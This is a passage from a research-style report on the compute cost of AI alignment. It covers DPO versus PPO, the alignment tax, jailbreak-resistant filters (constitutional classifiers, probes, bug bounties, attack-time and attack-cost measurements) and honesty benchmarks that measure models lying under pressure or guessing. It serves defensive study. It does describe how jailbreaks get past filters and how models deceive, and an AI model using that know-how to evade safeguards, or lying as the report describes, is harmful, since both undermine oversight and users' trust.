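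DPO can make a model more likely to give answers that nobody has compared, as Xu and colleagues show with a small example. A model can give answers A, B or C, and the data contain a single comparison, in which A beats B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the model stops giving B, even if it gives C 90% of the time. PPO wouldn't produce this result if the starting model never gave C, because PPO's penalty applies to the answers that the model writes.

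In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, with both methods on each of five datasets. PPO's safety score was 2.3 points higher on average, and its truthfulness score was 2.5 points lower.

Nearly all of the safety difference came from one dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots. With that dataset, DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4, both below the starting model's 91.8. With the other four datasets, the two methods scored within 0.7 points of each other, and DPO was slightly ahead on three. So with those four, DPO reached about the same safety level with less compute.

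The different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Xu and colleagues began with a model that gave safe answers 41.6% of the time, so most of the improvement had to come from preference training. For TÜLU 2, supervised fine-tuning had already raised the safety score from 32.7 to 91.8, and no preference dataset added more than 1.6 points. DPO seems to work well for small corrections, but when the model has to change a lot, DPO's fixed set of answers soon stops resembling what the model writes.

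*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports an extreme case in which three attempts at DPO on a small Portuguese model left its compliance with harmful requests unchanged, although the training measurements looked good. Those measurements track the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so they did not reveal that the model still began its own answers by complying. The project then turned to supervised fine-tuning on safety examples.

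### Back to fresh answers

More recent research favors training on answers the model writes during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared "offline" DPO with an "online" version in which the latest model writes new answers at every step. A separate reward model ranked the answers. On two tests of following instructions, the online version scored 57% and 46% higher than offline DPO. It also did slightly better than GRPO, so the fresh answers seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

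They also found that updating the model that writes the answers only once every five or ten steps worked about as well as updating it at every step, and it lets a developer generate many answers in parallel. Developers can therefore keep much of DPO's convenience without using a fixed dataset. But none of these tests measured safety.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the advantage. The number of comparisons needed to reach a remaining error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε² for any method that learns only from the starting model's answers (offline), and in proportion to ln(1/ε) with fresh answers (online). Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many comparisons offline but only twice as many online. The proof assumes a simplified model and feedback that follows the preference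 formula exactly, so real savings would be smaller. Still, it suggests that offline DPO becomes less efficient relative to online training as the target gets stricter, which matches the safety results.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defends offline training, arguing that it is much simpler in many settings and that better loss functions could fix some of DPO's weaknesses.

DPO needs roughly two to ten times less compute than PPO to reach a target like TÜLU 2's safety score. Over the period from InstructGPT in March 2022 to DPO's publication in May 2023, that is an annual factor of between 1.7 and 7. But DPO was a single improvement, and averaged from March 2022 to the end of 2026, the annual factor is only 1.1 to 1.6. For a target of 99.5% safe answers in Xu and colleagues' experiment, no gain can be calculated, because offline DPO never reached it.

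### Costs that moved elsewhere

Preparing the data can take much more compute than training on it. *Less Data, Better Alignment* also reports on its own method for selecting preference pairs. Training took 0.6 GPU-hours, less than a third of the time for DPO, but generating and scoring the answers took another 13.2. The resulting data can be reused with other training methods, so a developer might spread that compute over several runs. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) recommends that papers on reinforcement learning report both their total compute and how they divide it between generating answers, scoring them and updating the model.

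Developers can also start alignment during pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues describe earlier work that removed documents likely to teach models to write harmful text, which made the models less harmful but slightly worse at predicting language. A newer approach adds safety material. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a model trained on safety text near the end of pretraining with one trained on ordinary web text. Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, the kind of data that had made TÜLU 2 less safe.

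DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points in the web-text model and 6.8 in the safety-text model. The early safety material therefore prevented about a quarter of the loss, a useful but small effect. With a lower learning rate, the two models ended up with similar refusal rates.

Adding safety text to pretraining could also take a lot of compute. One percent of GPT-3's pretraining compute was 36 petaflop/s-days, about seven times what OpenAI used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning. If safety text replaces other text, the developer uses no extra compute, but the model may lose some ability. A count of alignment training compute would include neither the extra pretraining compute nor the lost ability.

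Some methods also shift compute from training to answering, as deliberative alignment does by having the model reason about safety rules when it answers. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model writes 200 extra tokens of reasoning per answer, which takes about 2.8 × 10^12 operations. After 1.2 million answers, the extra reasoning has used as much compute as the DPO run in the earlier example. A popular chatbot answers far more requests than that in a day. For a widely used model, a training method that shortens this reasoning could save more compute than one that makes training itself more efficient.

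### The alignment tax

Aligning a model can also make it less capable. This loss of ability, or the extra expense of aligning the model, is called the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that simple measures, such as a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, did not make large models perform worse. Reinforcement learning, however, lowered InstructGPT's scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French.

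OpenAI reduced the performance loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The model then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward without fully restoring the scores. Ouyang and colleagues worried about this alignment tax because developers might avoid an alignment method that made their products worse.

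Part of the alignment tax may come from a small share of the training data. Kim and colleagues sorted preference pairs by how strongly the original model already favored one of the two answers, then trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B model on each fifth of the data. The model trained on the fifth with the weakest leanings lost 0.08 points on a set of general ability tests, while the one trained on the fifth with the strongest leanings lost 3.48 points and also learned less about people's preferences.

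Their method avoids such pairs, along with pairs whose answers differ greatly in length or resemble general training material. The table shows the results for Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. "Preference accuracy" is how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training data (Llama 3.1 8B) | Loss of general ability | Gain in preference accuracy |
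|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 points | 8.67 points |
| A random 5% | 1.08 points | 7.00 points |
| A selected 5% | 0.93 points | 10.82 points |

Most of the reduction in the tax, which is more than 80% with selection, comes from training on less data, since a random sample of the same size does almost as well. Selection mainly improves preference accuracy, which is nearly four points higher than with the random sample. But a similar measurement looked good for the Portuguese model while its behavior stayed the same, so these results don't show that this model became more harmless.

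The drop from InstructGPT's tax to this one can't be converted to an annual factor either, because the studies used different models and tests. To put the taxes in a common unit, researchers could estimate how much extra pretraining compute an aligned model needs to recover its lost score. If it needed 10% more, that would be more than five times the compute used for all of InstructGPT's alignment training. But if capabilities efficiency improves sixfold a year, as the Rosetta Stone study estimates, a developer would make up the loss in about 19 days (ln 1.1 / ln 6 of a year).

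### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some alignment methods make models more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and much more useful. Even companies with little interest in safety adopted it, because assistants without it couldn't compete. The post also quotes Anthropic's 2022 RLHF study, which found that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

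One commenter replied that this credits alignment with benefits that come from training for helpfulness. If raters had ignored harmlessness and rewarded only useful answers, the model would probably have become even more capable. Checking the ethics of an action also takes some time, so that part of the alignment tax can't be negative. Another commenter argued that alignment training carries a tax even when it improves a model, if the lab could have bought a larger improvement with the same money.

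The post's defenders answered that alignment methods may sometimes be the most efficient way to gain certain abilities, and that improvements in alignment and capabilities are hard to separate in RLHF. A third critic accepted that alignment work might make AI more useful on average, but pointed out that a very powerful system could still be harder to build safely than dangerously.

Xu and colleagues' experiment partly supports the optimists. PPO made the model much safer and more helpful than it was at the start, while most versions of DPO made it safer but less helpful, so whether alignment carries a tax can depend on the training method. But the preference labels there rewarded helpfulness as well as safety. In Kim and colleagues' tests on harmlessness data alone, even the best selection of pairs left both models slightly less capable, by 0.93 points for Llama and 0.13 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5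 7B.

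## What does it cost to make refusals hard to get round?

Besides training a model to refuse, developers can run filters that read each request and answer, which takes extra compute every time someone uses the model. In early 2025, Anthropic's filters against questions about chemical weapons added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model they protected. In January 2026, a new version covering more kinds of weapons added roughly 1%. The added share of compute fell about 24-fold in under a year, but this comparison comes from one company, covers a narrow range of misuse and rests on two quite different tests.

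### An opponent who adapts

A fixed level of refusal robustness has to be defined by the effort needed to get round the refusals, such as the hours a skilled tester takes to find an attack that works. A list of known attacks isn't enough, because a developer can train a model until all of them fail, and someone may still find a new one that works. Tests of ordinary harmlessness can use the same requests every year because most users, unlike attackers, don't study a model's refusals to find a way round them.

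The hours mean little unless the tester also states what counts as success. Most of this research looks for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that these matter most because an untrained person trying to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed help at many steps. They give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps are not equally hard or independent.

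A jailbreak's success also depends on the quality of the answers, because jailbreaks can make a model less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other.

A defense can also get weaker without changing, because attackers share methods and build better tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A system that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 might now take much less time. To calculate a fair annual factor, testers would have to attack the old and new defenses with the same tools.

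### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters called constitutional classifiers. As in Constitutional AI, they used written rules in place of most human labels, but they trained a separate filter instead of the assistant. The method has four steps.

1. **Rules.** Researchers list the kinds of content to allow and to block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not.
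2. **Synthetic examples.** A model trained only to be helpful writes requests that cover the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. **Variation.** Language models translate and paraphrase the examples and disguise some of them as jailbreaks, including newly invented ones.
4. **Training.** One language model learns to classify requests and another learns to classify answers. Both also train on ordinary harmless text, so that they don't block everything that mentions chemistry.

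After each token the model writes, the answer filter estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore see an answer as the model writes it. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of defense contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts that human attackers had written.

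| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpfulness training only) | about 16% |
| Harmlessness training | about 14% |
| Harmlessness training and request filter | 2% |
| Harmlessness training and both filters | 0.5% |

Even the undefended model gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that their meaning changed. Harmlessness training helped very little against these prompts. Researchers have found ways to do ordinary harmlessness training with fewer labels and examples, but those results may therefore be almost no guide to what it takes to make refusals robust.

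### The human test and the cheap version

The study's best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that blocked questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic describes the test as "over 3,000" hours because of the low end of that interval.

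No report answered all ten target questions in at least half as much detail as an undefended model. When graders required about as much detail as the undefended model gave, the most successful attacker got answers to six questions across all their attempts. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a real product.

Anthropic then built a practical version with smaller filters, a longer list of allowed content and rules about chemical weapons only. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The filters added 23.7% to the compute for running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were all on the prototype, so they don't show how long the practical version would have withstood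 them.

Accounts of the human result also differ. Sharma and colleagues attribute the only apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 work, says that a bug bounty on the first generation did find one universal jailbreak.

### Three changes to the filters

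Cunningham and colleagues began by rebuilding the 2025 design, with one filter for requests and another for answers. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an undefended model would give. Four of the 13 produced answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find.

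The team's first change was to use a single filter that reads each answer together with the request, since an answer that looks harmless alone may be plainly harmful when read with the request. The change roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

Next, the team put a smaller filter in front, which checks everything and passes about 10% of conversations to the larger filter. Because the small filter can't refuse anything by itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. It costs about a third as much to run as the larger one, so the pair costs about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of what running the larger filter on everything would. The team also replaced the larger filter with a newer, more efficient one, which by itself cut the cost threefold.

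The last change replaced the small filter with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the protected model already produces while writing. For each token, the probe calculates

score = W · ψ + b

where ψ is the model's internal activity and W and b come from training. On a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate filter with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

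Training the probe was harder than running it. The labels apply to whole conversations, so even the innocent opening of a harmful conversation is labelled "harmful". The team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and, during training, gave most weight to the parts with the highest scores. The probe could then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to the larger filter, and a weighted average of their two scores determines whether the answer is blocked. Together they catch more attacks than either does alone, because they tend to miss different ones. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system needs about 5.5% of the compute it would take to run the larger filter on every conversation. The figure was 43% before, about eight times as high.

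| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for whole conversations | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute, but this compares the final system with the compute-heavy single filter in the second row, which they built during the same project. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold (100/3.5).

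### From 23.7% to 1%

Anthropic says that the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute for running Claude Opus 4. The original figure was 23.7%, so the added compute fell 24-fold in about 11 months, a rate of about 32-fold a year. The 29-fold saving gives a similar result, since it would reduce 23.7% to about 0.8%.

The two percentages use different denominators, however. The 23.7% is a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Opus 4 is a more expensive model. If a new model cost five times as much to run as an old one, an unchanged filter would fall from 23.7% of the running cost to 4.7%. The 29-fold figure is a better measure of how much the filters improved because it compares them with each other.

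The tests differed too:

| | Practical version, 2025 | Final system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions blocked | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Attackers | Automated combinations of techniques | People, for an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Target questions | 10 | 8 |
| Result | 4.4% of attempts succeeded | One serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
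| Effect on users | Refusals up 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of a month's traffic refused |

The final system covered more subjects and faced human attackers, so it probably met a harder target than the 2025 version. If so, efficiency improved by more than the 24-fold fall suggests.

It's less clear that the system is also harder to break than the rebuilt 2025 design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, but testers found only one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this good would still happen about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty program, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with two filters.

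The closest comparison on the capabilities side is the price of running open-weight models, which Gundlach and colleagues found fell about threefold per year after they removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The compute for Anthropic's filters fell 29-fold in a similar period. A factor of three came from the newer large filter and its more efficient software, which is arguably progress in capabilities. Excluding it leaves a gain of about tenfold, still well above the rate for running models.

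The filters' cost is unlikely to keep falling this fast. The 2025 filters were the first practical version of a new design, and large savings are easiest to find at that stage. Another 24-fold reduction would save less than 1% of the cost of running the model, so Anthropic has little reason to pursue it.

Running costs leave out the compute for generating training data and training the filters, as well as the human work of attacking them. Anthropic paid out $95,000 during the 2025 bounty program, or about $20 per estimated hour of participants' work. Most participants won no prize, so the payments probably understate the cost of the same work at normal wages.

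### The cost to harmless users

The prototype's 44% refusal rate shows why the target has to include a limit on over-refusal. A developer can make a filter more robust without using more compute by lowering the threshold for blocking. For the practical version, Sharma and colleagues set limits on extra refusals in several collections of harmless requests, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. A comparison of the compute needed over time would have to keep those limits the same.

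The estimated fall in refusals of harmless requests between the two generations ranges from 1.5-fold to 35-fold, depending on which 2025 system is the baseline. Anthropic says these refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about a third. Sharma and colleagues' improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of production traffic when applied to the full range of weapons, which would make the improvement 35-fold.

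Cheaper filtering also had a small price. Replacing the small filter with the probe cut compute eightfold but raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%.

A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but that is an average over all traffic, and most people never ask about toxins or pathogens. A chemist could run into refusals far more often. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did.

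OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example of the trade-off in trained refusals, without any filters. Its tests use difficult biology requests.

| Model | Safe responses to the most dangerous requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

Over three models, unnecessary refusals fell from about 30% to 1%, while unsafe responses to the most dangerous requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. Most users would probably call that an improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol is less safe than GPT-5.4 on these requests, so we couldn't calculate an efficiency gain for reaching GPT-5.4's level of safety even if OpenAI published its training costs. OpenAI reports better results on both measures for the next model, GPT-6 Astra.

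### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known evidence that refusals have become harder to get round is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would make two leading models answer dangerous biology questions. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the first model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on the second, which was released six months later.

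Extending that pace to a full year would give a 1,600-fold improvement, but in protection rather than efficiency. The Institute doesn't say what either defense cost. If the second developer had spent 50 times as much as the first, 40 times the protection would mean that efficiency had slightly fallen. Efficiency could also have risen. The expert broke the first model with a publicly known technique but needed a new one for the second, and blocking a known technique might add hours to an attacker's work for very little money.

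Attack times also vary with the kind of request and the developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reports that testers needed about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold gap. Davies also reports a tenfold range across different developers' latest models, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. The Institute hasn't named the two models in its 40-fold comparison. If they came from different developers, some of that gap may be due to differences between the developers rather than to when the models were made.

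Davies describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break. Someone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filter, and the developer can't repair that copy afterwards. A filter that adds only 1% to running costs therefore gives these models no lasting protection. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. The Institute reported in October 2026 that this works well for open-weight protein models, but that further training may undo it.

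More capable models are not reliably harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute thinks a defense's strength depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into it.

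The nonprofit FAR.AI measures robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's estimates for four models, based on running several hundred thousand prompts against them. In July 2026, the estimated cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

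The best defenses cost an attacker at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest. FAR.AI says that the best defenses took more than a year of steady investment, but doesn't say how much was invested. Its attack costs assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### What developers spend on testing

The GPT-5.6 system card discloses part of the compute OpenAI used to make refusals hard to get round. An automated search for universal jailbreaks took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chips ran at 40% of that rate, the search took about 3 × 10^23 operations, as many as pretraining GPT-3 and more than 50 times as many as all of InstructGPT's alignment training. The true figure may be lower, because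 chips often run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model.

This is a one-time expense, unlike the cost of a filter, and OpenAI can spread it over every request the model answers, although the company also continues automated testing after release. The best attack from the search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but on none after OpenAI strengthened its defenses.

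That didn't stop other attacks. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's defenses in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each round, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the filters classified each attempt, which real attackers can't do, so these times aren't comparable with the seven hours from 2025. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but the Institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

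OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques but hasn't said how much compute or human work they took.

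## Has honesty become cheaper to train?

Some developers' models now state far fewer known falsehoods, or guess far less often, than their earlier models did. The main public leaderboards for honesty show that it has improved, but they don't list the training cost behind each score, so they can't be used to tell whether honesty has become cheaper to train.

Honesty can also fail in several ways, and testers score them differently:

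- **Stating a known falsehood.** The model contradicts what it says when nobody is pressing it to lie.
- **Agreeing with a user's error**, which researchers call sycophancy. Testers build a false claim into a question and count how often the model goes along with it.
- **Inventing facts.** Testers ask factual questions and count the wrong answers.
- **Hiding uncertainty.** Testers check whether the model declines when it doesn't know, or whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

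A model can do well on one of these and worse on another. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had an honesty score of 95.4% under pressure to lie and 80.0% on questions with false premises.

### What the model believes and what it says

The score for honesty under pressure comes from MASK, the test that compares a model's statements with its beliefs. Ren and colleagues built it from 1,500 examples, each about a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). People wrote the prompts that press the model to misstate the answer. The testers establish the model's belief by asking the neutral question three times, plus two related questions for yes-or-no claims. A judge model extracts the value from each answer, and a program compares the belief with the answer given under pressure.

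The team left out prompts that present new evidence, because a model might reasonably change its mind. They also avoided stock names such as John Doe, which could reveal that the prompt was a test. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases.

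Models trained with more compute tended to score lower on honesty, with a moderately strong rank correlation of −0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scoring may explain part of this. MASK counts a response as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model and a large one lie at the same rate, in half of the examples where they have a belief. If the small model has a belief in 60% of all examples and the large one in 90%, the small model's honesty score is 70% and the large model's is 55%.

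Still, Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning, and nothing in these results suggests that more pretraining makes a model honest. A later comparison supports their explanation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports honesty of 69.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 93.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, but almost the same accuracy (86.5% and 85.4%), so the newer model's higher honesty can't have come from knowing more of the answers.

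### Later scores

Scale AI, the data company that helped create MASK, keeps 500 of the examples private so that developers can't train on them. The table compares earlier and later models from four developers, using Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard as of September 2025.

| Developer | Earlier model | Honesty | Later model | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 79.0% | Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3% |
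| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4% | Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1% | GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025) | 57.3% | R1 (May 2025) | 53.0% |

Anthropic's score rose and Meta's fell. The changes at OpenAI and DeepSeek were within the margin of error. A later OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, did much better, scoring 88.3% in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). So honesty did not improve across all the developers' models, as it might have if it had come to take few resources to train.

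Anthropic's scores have also largely stopped rising. According to the digest, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, about the same as the earlier Sonnet 4. When scores are this close to the maximum, a developer could cut the cost of honesty training to a tenth and the score would hardly change.

Reasoning before answering can raise a model's honesty score without changing the training data. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% without extended reasoning and 82.1% with it. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7%, 48.9% and 46.8% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so using more compute to answer doesn't reliably improve honesty.

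Scores from different studies are hard to combine. Llama 3.1 405B scored 72% in Ren and colleagues' paper and 61.4% on the private examples. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used a cheaper judge model than the original and counted an answer as honest if it matched either the model's belief or the truth.

Evasive answers cause a bigger discrepancy. The usual honesty score gives full credit when a model evades the question or has no clear belief, which happens in roughly 25–35% of cases. The Code World Model report defines honesty as the share of honest responses. By that stricter definition, none of the leading models that Ren and colleagues show exceeded 46%, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% by the usual one. The report's own model scored around 45%, so it may be more honest than a comparison with the leaderboard suggests.

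A good MASK score may also be a poor predictor of deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models on MASK's public examples. The models had also played a game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but had about average win rates as the impostor. With only 12 models, the study found no statistically significant relationship between the two measures.

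### How often models guess

MASK doesn't count invented facts as lies, because a model that makes up a date may have no belief about it to contradict. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this problem for the firm Artificial Analysis. It had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a model could decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

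The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

In autumn 2026, the rate varied widely among leading models. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

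These figures don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of its answers wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so readers can calculate the full breakdown. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Guessing rate |
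|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 but has a higher guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, so fewer remain, and it guesses on more than half of those. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the last would have a guessing rate of 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it must have answered between about 12% and 21% of all questions wrong.

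A low rate can mislead in the opposite way, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than nearly all the leading models. An efficiency target for guessing therefore needs a minimum accuracy, just as a target for harmlessness needs a limit on over-refusal. The target also has to specify how long the model reasons, because Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort with the same training.

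Developers' own figures can differ widely from independent ones. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2%. OpenAI said its changes were meant to give the best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis puts the same model at 50%. A company's hallucination rate means little unless readers know which questions were asked and what the denominator was. Even on a single test, Opus 5.5's rate falls from 50% to 17% if the denominator includes all questions.

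The trend is uncertain because the test has changed. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a hard question, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The guessing rate of Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Argon less than a year later. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, revised unclear ones and added new ones. Removing easy questions should affect accuracy more than the guessing rate, because models seldom got those questions wrong. So most of Google's improvement is probably real, but we can't tell from these results how much Google spent on it.

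### What it takes to make a model more honest

Some of this improvement may need very little extra data or compute. Ordinary tests reward guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than declining, and a developer who trains a model on such scores teaches it to guess. The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

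p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, as in Artificial Analysis' net score, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 4, the threshold rises to 80%.

Changing λ takes no new labels, and it takes hardly any more compute if the developer already trains on questions with known answers. But the model has to learn to estimate p, and a high penalty makes it withhold many correct answers. With λ at 4, it would decline questions it had a 70% chance of getting right.

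For lying under pressure, the cheapest remedy is to ask for honesty. Ren and colleagues put an extra instruction at the start of each prompt, asking the model to be honest and truthful. They also tried a method called LoRRA, which trains a small set of added parameters so that the model behaves more as it does when told to be honest. For each text x, LoRRA aims for this pattern of internal activity:

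target = Act(x) + α(Act(x⁺) − Act(x⁻))

Here Act(x) is the model's normal activity, x⁺ is the text with an instruction to be honest, x⁻ is the text with an instruction to be dishonest, and α sets the size of the change. The contrast comes from the model's own activity under the two instructions, so nobody has to label answers as honest or dishonest.

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three versions of it on Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 53.6% on MASK without steering and between 75.5% and 81.2% with it.

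| Method | Model | Gain in honesty score | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty instruction | Llama 2 7B | 12.2 points | About 20 tokens in every prompt |
| Honesty instruction | Llama 2 13B | 8.8 points | About 20 tokens in every prompt |
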